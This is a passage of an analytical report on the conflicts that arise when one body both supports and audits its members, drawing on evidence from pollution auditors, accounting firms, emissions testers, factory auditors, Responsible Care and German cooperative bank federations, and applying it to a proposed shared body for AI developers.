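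The trial introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and doubted that some would work alone. Auditors could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant, and a plant that still chose its own auditor could pick one known to be lenient. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks mattered. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the usual system, just when the bonus began. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants in the usual system. A shared AI body that copied only the central pool could not count on getting Gujarat's results.

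Auditors in both systems gave the plants recommendations, so a little advice is evidently compatible with fairly honest reporting. But the trial did not vary the amount of advice, and a few suggestions at the end of an audit are much less help than months of training for a developer's staff. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might in time start colluding with the auditors.

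### Experts who have taken a side

A trainer may unknowingly be too kind to a start-up she has coached, whereas an auditor who writes down a reading that nobody took knows it is false. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for unconscious bias of the trainer's kind in three experiments.

The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a difference of just under 0.4 standard deviations. When the auditors gave their own figures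 for the accounts, the two groups did not differ significantly.

These auditors may have been more careful than usual. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the cases were imaginary, and nobody lost a client by being strict.

In the second experiment, 112 students and members of the public negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a confidential estimate of the company's value and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. Sellers' agents thought their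 role had raised their estimates by only $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.1 million.

Some agents received a flat fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the confidential estimates, but there were only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

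In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The gap between the two sides was $5.2 million, or about one standard deviation. A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client did not significantly widen it. Agents who never met their clients favoured them somewhat less, but the difference could have been due to chance.

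Loyalty may not be the whole explanation. The agents had seen their clients' valuations before giving theirs, and people tend to stay close to the first number they see. In the second experiment, the gap remained after Moore and colleagues adjusted for the clients' figures, though the agents could also have been sticking to the advice they had just given. A $3 bonus is a weak incentive compared with a professional's fear of losing a licence.

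A firewall inside a combined AI body would help with some of this by stopping the person who advised a developer from judging it. But it might not be enough, because the auditors in the first experiment had advised nobody, and a line in the instructions about who had hired them still shifted their answers.

Moore and colleagues doubt that penalties can cure a bias that people don't notice. The Gujarat results are weak evidence against them, because auditors there reported a number that somebody else could measure again. AI audits include some measurements of this kind and some judgements that are harder to check. If an auditor misreported the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses, a back-check could expose the false figure, much as it could for a pollution reading. Judging whether a start-up's plan for handling incidents is "adequate" is more like the ambiguous accounting cases,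 where an examiner can be lenient and still sincere. Changing how auditors are paid and back-checking their work will probably reduce bias less in such cases.

### Disclosing the conflict

Printing on every certificate that the examiner's employer had also trained the developer would be a much cheaper remedy, but this sort of disclosure can make matters worse. In the experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate amounts such as the value of a jar of coins, and earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who disclosed this conflict exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

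There are two likely reasons. Advisers who have given a warning may feel less obliged to restrain themselves, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also raise their figures because they expect listeners to adjust them downward. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and concluded that each can bias advice further.

Later results are mixed. Sah (2019), in *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest*, repeated an experiment on house prices. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but disclosure had little or no apparent effect on the people receiving the advice. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which disclosure made no overall difference. The advisers did not expect listeners to react much and did not think disclosure made deception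 more acceptable.

Professional norms may explain some of the disagreement. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was self-interest. Professional financial and medical advisers typically became less biased. An AI examiner, however, has to decide who her client is. If she thinks it is the developer, a reminder to put clients first could make her more lenient.

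Other experimenters found that disclosure worked when advisers had a reputation to protect or when listeners could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew the range containing the true value, and many gave figures outside it. In one design, the computer punished every bad adviser whose client chose to use sanctions, even if the client had not noticed the lie. In medicine, by contrast, a biased doctor usually has a plausible reason for the prescription. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in the dispute, but the objection seems sound and applies to AI too. A hospital that buys a certified model can rarely tell whether the examiner missed a flaw because of bias, bad luck or an honest mistake. A disclosure notice would be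 more useful if back-checks also showed how often the examiner's past reports had been wrong.

### What support achieves

The conflicts of interest in a body that both supports and audits developers are justified only if its support works. *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care* (King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Tanzania of SafeCare, a programme that scores private and church-run health facilities against 170 standards and helps them to improve. The researchers randomly assigned 237 facilities to two groups. All received an initial assessment, but only the 118 in one group then got an improvement plan and mentoring visits. The programme also offered those 118 training, though seven of the other facilities attended some of it. Facilities in both groups could apply for loans.

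About two years later, the researchers collected their own data rather than relying on SafeCare's scores. Fieldworkers watched how staff prevented infections, and healthy actors posed as patients with conditions such as asthma or tuberculosis. The programme's staff did not know what the researchers would measure.

An earlier trial in South Africa had a similar design. Salmon, Heavens and colleagues (2003), in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care*, followed 20 randomly chosen public hospitals, half of which entered an accreditation programme straight away. The accrediting body measured that half against its standards, told them the results and helped them to improve. It measured the other hospitals without giving them feedback or help.

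| Trial and measure | Measured by | With support | Without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania: score against the programme's standards | The programme | 55.2% | 50.8% |
| Tanzania: infection risks handled correctly | Researchers | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Tanzania: undercover patients treated correctly | Researchers | 27.0% | 29.2% |
| South Africa: compliance with the accreditor's standards | The accreditor | 76% | 38% |
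| South Africa: eight indicators of hospital quality | Researchers | Little or no effect, except on nurses' opinions of quality | – |

In both trials, the organisation that gave the help recorded an improvement, but outsiders mostly could not find it. The difference in Tanzania's infection figures was not statistically significant, and the undercover patients fared slightly worse at the facilities that had received support.

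One explanation is that the facilities received too little help. The supported facilities in Tanzania received about three of five planned mentoring visits, and only two of them got loans. Another is that the standards covered areas such as record-keeping and management, which can improve without changing how a nurse treats a patient. The assessors may also have scored too generously. In Tanzania, they had mentored some of the facilities they scored and knew which ones. Neither trial can distinguish between these explanations, because no second examiner applied the same standards to the same facilities.

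The South African study had practical problems too. Several hospitals were still working towards accreditation when it ended, and delays disrupted the timing of the researchers' measurements. In a commentary, the accrediting body's chief executive and two colleagues blamed such flaws for the disappointing results. They may be partly right, although one would expect a doubling of the score to bring some measurable improvement.

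An AI body could make the same mistake if it taught developers to satisfy its own checklist and then reported their rising scores as progress. The nearest equivalent of an undercover patient would be a tester who poses as an ordinary user and makes requests that neither the trainers nor the developer has seen.

### Trials of advice and inspection

Two workplace safety trials compared advice with inspection. In Ontario, *A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health* (Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues, 2012) randomly assigned 2,153 manufacturing firms with poor safety records to three groups. Industry safety associations offered advice to one group, the labour ministry targeted another for inspection, and the third got the usual services. Injury claims followed similar trends in all three groups over the next 21 months. Only 63% of the firms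 offered advice accepted it. The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections* (2012) notes that many firms outside the inspection group had also been inspected recently, which would have hidden some of the benefit of inspection.

*Effects of the Labour Inspectorate Authority's regulatory tools* (Finnanger Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2022) compared home-care services in 96 Norwegian municipalities. The same inspectorate carried out inspections in 30 municipalities, led a one-time workshop for each of another 31, and did neither in the remaining 35. Staff in the workshop group later reported slightly more control over their work and better leadership, but no effect in either group was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. About two thirds of the participants had dropped out by the end. The inspectors also gave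 advice during inspections, so the two treatments overlapped.

Both trials compared advice with inspection, and neither assigned any group to receive both. A Danish trial registered on MedPath comes closer. Every workplace has received an official notice after an inspection, and some get an extra meeting at which the inspectorate offers guidance. But no group gets the extra guidance from somebody else, so the trial lacks the comparison that matters for a combined body.

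No published trial appears to have made that comparison. In an AI trial, two groups of small developers would receive the same training and the same kind of audit. One body would do both jobs for the first group, and two separate bodies would share them for the second. Outside testers would then back-check both groups. Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, they could test exactly what the examiner tested, because a developer can save that version of the model, while a factory's wastewater changes from day to day.

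Until someone runs such a trial, the experimental case for a shared AI body depends on how it assigns, pays and checks its examiners. The Gujarat experiment tested those arrangements together. Its auditors offered plants little more than recommendations, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity.

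## Statistical studies of examiners who also sell help

Without such a trial, researchers must study choices that examiners and clients have already made. They compare clients that bought help from their examiner with those that didn't, or examiners that sell many services with those that sell few, and look for signs of leniency. Their records can cover thousands of companies over many years, but nobody assigned the help at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

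Suppose 100 AI developers join a body that offers training and another 100 stay out. Weak developers need training most, so 50 of the members start with a serious flaw, compared with 20 of the outsiders. The training repairs 15 of the 50. A researcher who compares the groups only after the training finds 35 flawed members and 20 flawed outsiders, and may conclude that the body does harm. If careful developers had been more likely to join, the same comparison would have made the body look more effective than it was.

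Statisticians call this problem selection. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as size, but not for how seriously a founder takes safety. They can compare a client before and after it bought help, which accounts for any trait that stays the same. Sometimes they can also use a rule change that affected everyone, including those who didn't want it.

### Accounting firms that sell other services

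Most of the evidence concerns accounting firms that sell tax advice, computer systems and other services to companies whose accounts they audit. Two studies from 2002 reached opposite conclusions.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked for signs that managers had manipulated their companies' reported profits. Reported profit includes estimated entries, called accruals, for things like bills that customers will never pay. Researchers predict how large a company's accruals should be and treat the unexplained remainder, called "discretionary" accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation. Companies that paid their auditors more for services other than the audit had larger discretionary accruals and more often met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed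 the opposite pattern. The working-paper version, *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees* (2002), used statements that companies filed between February and June 2001 and found no link with other profit targets.

In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested whether auditors who earned more from a client for other services were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive. Clients dread these warnings because they make it harder to raise money, so an auditor made lenient by fees should give fewer of them. They found no such link, even after allowing for the possibility that a company's troubles affected both the fees it paid and its auditor's opinion.

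A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged the Frankel result. Their results differed once they adjusted accruals for each company's performance, and they found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. Fees still had some connection with the overall size of discretionary accruals, but none with accruals that raised profit, the kind a lenient auditor would presumably allow.

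Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, used restatements as a more direct measure. A company restates its accounts when it admits that the published ones were wrong, which usually means the auditor missed or tolerated an error. The researchers compared the detailed fees of companies that restated accounts from 1995 to 2000 with those of similar companies that did not. Companies that paid their auditors to design financial computer systems or do internal audit work were not significantly more likely to restate. This is surprising, because self-review should be worst where an auditor relies on a system that a colleague designed. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors restated less often, and those that bought unspecified services restated more often.

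Selection could affect this comparison too. Some companies chose not to buy permitted services from their auditors even before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned several kinds. If those companies also kept more careful books, the comparison would make the extra services look worse than they were.

*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. Of the 19 it lists on going-concern opinions, ten found no link with non-audit services, four found that auditors who sold more of these services issued fewer warnings, and five got results that varied with the service, the auditor or the period. Across all measures of audit quality, the most common finding was no significant effect, though most British studies found that quality fell. The reviewers conclude that the evidence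 does not justify restricting these services to improve actual audit quality. That conclusion may be too confident, since many of the samples contained few warnings or restatements, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

### Why the results conflict

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, and every substitute measure has faults. A company with many long contracts has to estimate more of its profit, so its accruals can look suspicious even when its managers are honest. A company that narrowly beats a forecast may just have had a good quarter. An auditor who gives no warning about a struggling company may be right, because many struggling companies survive. Restatements are better evidence, but they are rare. They did best when Rajgopal and colleagues checked the usual measures against allegations of poor auditing.

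A more basic difficulty is that good advice can look like leniency. Quick and colleagues describe a 2015 study by De Simone and others, which found that American companies that bought tax services from their auditor were much less likely to disclose a serious weakness in their financial controls. De Simone and colleagues concluded that the companies had fixed the weaknesses in time, though a sceptic would suspect that the auditors had kept quiet. Likewise, if an AI body's members rarely failed its audits, the pass rate alone would not show whether the body was teaching them well or examining them leniently.

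Two real effects can also cancel each other out. If advisory work raised the separate examiner's chance of finding a flaw in the earlier model from 60% to 76%, but cut the chance of reporting it from 95% to 75%, the share of remaining flaws reported would stay at 57%. A statistician would find no effect, although the body would now be hiding 25% of the flaws it found, up from 5%.

Researchers can separate these effects by looking at advice that an accounting firm hopes to sell a client next year. The firm can't yet have learned anything about the client from that work, but the prospect of selling it can already tempt the firm to be lenient. A 2014 study in the review, by Causholli and colleagues, found that such future sales were associated with lower-quality accounts in the United States before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not afterwards. This is some of the better evidence that the temptation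 is real and that rules can reduce it. However, managers who use aggressive accounting may also be more inclined to hire consultants, which could explain some of the link.

The results also depend on how fees are measured. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners* describes research by Larcker that covered more than 5,000 company-years from 2000 and 2001. Earlier studies had mostly used the share of a client's fees that came from other services. That share does not show how much the auditor depends on the client, because a small company might spend 80% of its fees on advice and still provide a tiny part of the auditor's income. In the published version, Larcker and Richardson (2004) found that a high share was associated with lower quality, but that greater importance of the client to the auditor was associated with higher quality. This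 fits DeAngelo's argument that auditors with a reputation to lose may be strict even with valuable clients.

Selling advice may weaken audits by distracting auditors as well as by creating conflicts of interest. In a 2021 study of American audit offices, Beardsley and colleagues found more restatements among the clients of offices that concentrated on non-audit services, and attributed this to distraction. This gives some support to Friedman and Mahieux's worry that advisory work weakens the incentive to invest in audits. A firewall would not solve this problem if the head of the organisation still cared more about the advisory side.

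Published studies may also exaggerate the link in either direction, because journals are more likely to publish significant results and researchers can try several measures until one gives such a result. Quick and colleagues therefore think it even more likely that no robust link exists.

### What investors believe

The evidence on whether auditors appear independent is more consistent. In most of the studies that Quick and colleagues reviewed, investors reacted badly when a company's auditor earned a lot from other services. For example, they gave less weight to the company's reported profits or demanded a higher return on its shares. Tax services were often an exception.

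Frankel and colleagues found an early sign of this reaction when they studied companies that disclosed unexpectedly high fees for non-audit services. These companies had lower share returns on the day they filed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that the researchers considered this only "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a poor audit. The effect was small and disappeared over longer periods.

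*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that investors are wrong about the danger, but also that they are right and the usual measures of quality are too weak to detect the harm. Investors might also be reacting to something else, such as the news that a company needs so many consultants.

An AI certificate is useful only if people trust it. Quick and colleagues note that people with less accounting expertise see more harm in auditors selling other services. Many buyers of AI systems will know little about AI testing, so a combined body could examine its members strictly and still struggle to win a hospital's trust. Separating the two roles might then raise confidence without improving the examinations.

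### Vehicle emissions testers

Private examiners in many industries may play down problems to keep a client or sell it something else, as Toffel (2017) notes in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*. Far more data on this is available from vehicle testing than from accounting. In *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, Pierce and Toffel (2013) analysed millions of emissions tests from an American state that had outsourced testing to private firms, to see whether a tester's strictness depended on what else it sold and how its owners ran it.

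Selling other services can give an examiner reasons to be strict or lenient. A garage that repairs cars might gain from failing a car, because the owner then needs a repair, or from passing it, because a grateful owner may return for the next service. A firm with other profitable business may also have more to lose if the government punishes it for a false result. Pierce and Toffel found that particular combinations of services, and particular forms of governance, made testers less lenient. Toffel and two other colleagues later cited the same study as evidence that testers are more lenient when they have profitable opportunities to sell other services.

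For an AI body, the effect would probably depend on when it earns its money. Charging developers for repairs after a failed audit would give it a reason to fail them, while relying on yearly training subscriptions would give it a reason to keep members happy. Free training funded by a public grant would create neither incentive, though the staff might still want the developers they had trained to do well.

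A change in the law can expose cheating without a comparison between kinds of tester. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions limit. Over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed, too soon for old cars to have become cleaner. The results also had a sudden break at the limit, like the cluster of readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat. Anyone who oversees an AI examiner could look for the same pattern by raising a pass mark without notice and checking whether scores rise with it.

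Competition between testers adds to the pressure to pass cars, since a driver can take a polluting car to a more lenient garage. In *A Case for Smog-Check Monopolies*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found the incentive to misreport so strong in Chile that they recommend a single inspection firm for each local market, with firms competing for the contract. Where Chile used this arrangement, vehicle emissions fell substantially and permanently, and service did not get worse. This supports making a shared AI body its members' only examiner, provided they can't replace it after a harsh report. A monopoly that its members govern would lack that protection.

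### Factory auditors

Clothing brands and other large buyers hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, blocked exits and unpaid wages, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

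This study handles selection better than most. Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. The auditing company chose its teams mainly by language and availability, which had little to do with how bad a factory was. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews gave no sign that they based this on a factory's record.

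| Circumstance | Difference in violations reported per audit |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more in-house course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| It was the factory's fourth audit, instead of its first | 2.8 fewer |

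Familiarity has a fairly small effect, about 4%. If the figures reflect cause and effect, two extra training courses would roughly offset it. Postgraduate degrees made no significant difference. A shared body that has to reuse its few specialists could therefore reduce some of the harm by training them well, and could rotate them when it has enough staff.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory paid them, a much smaller effect than the Gujarat reforms had on false reports. The two figures measure different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that the factories mostly did not choose their auditors. Changing who pays the examiner may matter less than changing who can dismiss them.

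Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, but had no back-checks to show how many existed. When a returning auditor reported fewer violations, she probably overlooked some, since the analysis allowed for the fall in reported violations from one audit to the next. That fall is harder to interpret, because factories may have fixed their problems or learned what to hide. The study looked at training for auditors and did not test what happens when an auditor trains the factory.

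### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry has a long record of shared support with very little examination. Its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people a few years earlier, and the public blamed the whole industry. Members had to adopt six codes with over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association held thousands of meetings a year where companies could learn from one another, and later offered help to those that seemed slow. When King and Lenox (2000) assessed the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

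King and Lenox used a public inventory in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and about 160 by 1996.

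The members were bigger and better known than other chemical companies, but also dirtier. Companies in especially polluting parts of the industry joined more often. Weak companies had good reasons to join, since they had the most to learn and membership made them harder to tell apart from cleaner rivals. It also gave them some protection after an accident, because they could point out that they followed the industry's accepted practice.

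Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. After 1990, the yearly fall in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at the companies that did not join.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test rested on few cases. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Selection alone does not easily explain the disappointing result, since dirty companies usually improved faster than clean ones, which gave members an advantage.

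The association later made the programme stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor. The certification covered both headquarters and individual facilities, and members also had to publish performance data, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

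Later studies of certification are less encouraging. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. To reduce the selection problem, the study used outside factors that should affect whether a company joins but not how much it pollutes. It found no detectable average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found a similar result for accidents at 1,136 facilities.

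One possible reason is that the certifiers check a company's management system rather than its pollution. *Management System Certification*, from the American Chemistry Council (the same association under its present name), describes this system as a set of policies and procedures. A company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones, no matter how independent the certifier is.

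### What such studies could show about a combined AI body

A combined AI body would attract members for the same reasons Responsible Care did. Some developers would join because they needed help, some because they wanted protection from criticism, and some because they were already careful and hoped to prove it. A comparison with non-members could therefore favour either group without revealing much about the body's effect. King and Lenox at least had emissions data for both members and non-members from before the programme began. There is no comparable public inventory of flaws in small developers' models, and the body's own examiners would have written most of the records on its members.

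Researchers could learn more from comparisons within the body. If it assigned examiners by availability, as the factory auditing company did, some developers would be examined by the person who had trained them and others by a stranger. Outside testers could then check whether the trainers had missed or hidden more flaws than the strangers, which would show whether a firewall between staff members is worth having. The comparison could not detect whether strangers were also going easy on developers to protect the body's reputation as a teacher, because both groups would work for the body and could share that motive.

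## Cooperative banking: federations that train, support and audit their members

Small cooperative banks have relied for well over a century on bodies that both support and audit them. The customers of a cooperative bank own it and have one vote each, and many of these banks started in villages where nobody had ever worked in a bank. In Germany, regional associations taught local people to run the banks, sold them printed account books and then audited the completed books. Their successors still advise, train and audit hundreds of banks. Member banks have rarely gone bankrupt, but several have recently needed very expensive rescues.

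### Village banks and the law of 1889

The first German credit cooperatives opened in the 1850s to lend to small farmers, craftsmen and shopkeepers whom other banks neglected. By the First World War there were about 19,000 of them, with 8% of all German bank liabilities, according to *El "amigo y consejero"* (Guinnane, 2001), a history of their management and audits. They could lend cheaply because members knew their neighbours and could judge who would repay.

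However, few of the neighbours could keep accounts. Volunteers sat on the management board, which approved loans, and on a supervisory committee, which checked the board. In most rural cooperatives only the treasurer was paid. He was often a schoolteacher who kept the cash and the books in his spare time, sometimes at home. The treasurer at Leer earned 400 marks from the cooperative in 1905, when a local teacher's salary was about 1,750 marks. Manuals for treasurers presented double-entry bookkeeping as a novelty and explained how percentages work. An AI start-up may similarly know hospital wards well but have never run a safety test.

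The cooperatives belonged to rival groups. The main ones had grown up around the founders Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch in the towns, and Friedrich Raiffeisen and Wilhelm Haas in the countryside. Some of their regional associations had audited members since the 1870s. Opponents of the movement wanted state officials to do the audits, which Schulze-Delitzsch saw as a first step towards government control. The law of 1889 was a compromise that required every cooperative to have an audit at least every two years, but let the associations audit their own members. Cooperatives outside the associations used other auditors, mostly bank employees, notaries, mayors and company managers.

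### The auditor as teacher

An association's auditor usually visited the cooperative in person. He checked the arithmetic, the loan documents and the minutes, talked to the treasurer and both committees, and wrote a report. *Diversification, Liquidity, and Supervision for Small Financial Institutions* (Guinnane, 1995) describes how the supervisory committee then had to present the report at the next general meeting and explain what it had done about any faults. In the Raiffeisen group, an audit took 3.7 days on average in 1906, including time spent travelling and persuading other villages to start cooperatives.

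The first auditors were mostly promoters of the cooperative movement. In 1913 the Raiffeisen group set up a 516-hour course for new auditors, with 96 hours on cooperative law and 90 on bookkeeping, but only 42 on auditing itself.

The associations also taught the cooperatives. They published manuals with interest tables, sold ledgers and blank promissory notes, and used their journals to print cases from real audits. From the late 1890s they also ran courses, which lasted four to six days for treasurers and one day for committee members. A little over 300 people attended the Raiffeisen group's courses in one year shortly before the war. The group had about 4,400 credit cooperatives, so most treasurers must have learned from print or from the auditor's visit.

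Auditors were outsiders, often younger than the respected villagers whose work they judged. The movement's writers tried to soften this by calling the auditor a "friend and adviser". Auditors usually corrected bookkeeping errors without comment. They were stricter about a large loan that the supervisory committee had never approved, or a committee that had stopped meeting. Even these faults rarely led to a bad report if the cooperative fixed them quickly.

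This arrangement involved some self-review. The association's auditor might examine books kept on the association's own forms by a treasurer who had taken its course and followed its advice from the previous year. But whether the cash matched the books did not depend on who had designed the forms.

### What the auditors found and what they could do

The supervisory committees that were supposed to check the managers were the weakest part of many cooperatives. In 1907 the Raiffeisen group's Berlin association rated 57% of treasurers "good" or "very good", but only about 40% of management boards and 35% of supervisory committees. An outside auditor was therefore often the only person who looked at the books critically.

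The Raiffeisen auditors reported seven cases of embezzlement among 3,301 cooperatives in 1906 and four among 3,339 in 1907. These counts exclude undetected theft. In one case near Berlin, a treasurer withdrew money from the cooperative's account and showed his board false receipts. The association's audit missed the fraud, but the supervisory committee caught him. In 1912 Germany's highest court ruled that an association did not have to pay for losses its auditor had failed to prevent.

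Auditors could not force a cooperative to follow their advice, but the association could expel the cooperative, though it rarely did, or make borrowing harder for it. Most rural cooperatives used a regional bank, known as a Central, that took their spare deposits and lent to those short of cash. A Central consulted the auditors before approving a loan.

Sometimes a stern letter was enough to get a cooperative to correct its problems. In March 1909 an auditor named Schwamborn visited a new cooperative in the village of Miel. Its board had met once in the previous year, its general assembly had never met, and the head of its supervisory committee had died more than a year earlier and had not been replaced. One depositor had placed 30,000 marks with the cooperative. The association gave the managers four weeks to report on what they had done in response, and a second audit in June was satisfactory.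 In Limbach, by contrast, auditors repeatedly found that the cooperative had ignored the previous year's advice.

Many cooperatives complained about the cost. In 1910 a member of the Raiffeisen association in East Prussia paid 20 marks a year plus 3% of its profit, and another 10 marks plus expenses for each day of the audit. Fees did not usually cover an association's costs, so the Centrals and small state grants made up the difference. Other cooperatives resented the interference. The association in Thuringia, for example, told its members they should keep fixed opening hours. The Bavarian association blamed the complaints on rival associations trying to lure its members away.

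Guinnane concludes that nobody can estimate how well the associations worked. Most of the evidence comes from their own publications, and the cooperatives outside them were too few and too different to provide a fair comparison. In 1914 only 2% of cooperatives with unlimited liability, whose members had to cover all their debts, belonged to no association. Those cooperatives were nearly twice as large as the rural ones that did belong, and some were outside because an association had expelled them. One writer claimed in 1940 that cooperatives outside the associations went bankrupt more often, but Guinnane could not find the data behind the claim.

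### Strict in private, discreet in public

The associations had good reason to be strict because the public treated each group of cooperatives as a brand. The groups' newspapers eagerly reported scandals in other groups, and a dishonest treasurer in one Raiffeisen village could frighten depositors in the next. Guinnane compares this to a fast-food chain, where poor hygiene at one restaurant hurts all the others. An auditor who worked for the whole group had to consider the danger a risky loan posed to neighbouring cooperatives, which the cooperative making the loan ignored.

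The auditors also had a career interest in auditing carefully, because their skills were hard to use outside the movement and a growing group offered more promotions than a shrinking one. A private auditor who passed a bad cooperative lost some reputation but still had other clients. From 1906 the Raiffeisen group also used "super-auditors" to repeat selected audits, an early form of the back-checks in Gujarat.

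The same shared reputation gave the associations a reason to keep problems quiet. In 1899 an auditor found that the late treasurer of the Maulburg cooperative had taken about 1,275 marks. The auditor reminded the members that none of them had objected to the previous year's false accounts, and within days the treasurer's widow and children had signed an agreement to repay the money. In Selters, where a treasurer's dishonesty cost nearly 100,000 marks, the association persuaded him and the managers to repay part of it, and the Central lent the rest. The associations did publish yearly totals of the embezzlements they uncovered, which helped to justify their fees.

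Keeping a bank's problems quiet did little harm to depositors as long as somebody replaced the missing money. An AI body might likewise press a developer hard to fix a flaw without telling the developer's customers. But fixing the flaw would not make up for bad advice that a medical chatbot had already given a patient.

### The German federations today

Before the First World War, leaders of the movement disagreed about whether every cooperative should have to join an association. Hans Crüger, who led the Schulze-Delitzsch group, argued in 1913 that associations would then have to accept weak cooperatives they could otherwise turn away, and their audits would get worse. Another writer, Petersen, replied that compulsory membership would improve discipline, even if each cooperative could choose its association. The Nazi government made membership compulsory in 1934, and it remains compulsory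 today.

A German company normally appoints its auditor each year, but a cooperative keeps its federation's auditors for as long as it is a member. Defenders say this makes the auditors more independent, and they want high barriers to switching so that members can't shop around. *Regulation and supervision of financial cooperatives* (Coelho, Mazzillo and colleagues, 2019) notes that the audit can go well beyond the accounts, to subjects such as risk management, pay, computer systems and money laundering.

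To limit self-review, the law excludes from an audit anyone who could influence the result and has, for instance, kept the member's books or run its internal audit. The federation may still do both kinds of work through different people. The international code for accountants is stricter about banks and bars the whole firm from services that create a self-review threat.

The federations get their right to audit from the German states, which also supervise them. Genossenschaftsverband Weser-Ems' *Transparenzbericht 2025* explains that EU law requires a federation that audits public interest entities to publish a yearly account of its structure and organisation. Genoverband's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026) covers pay, finances and quality control. Some cooperative groups have opposed plans for closer state supervision because they expect more paperwork and less independence.

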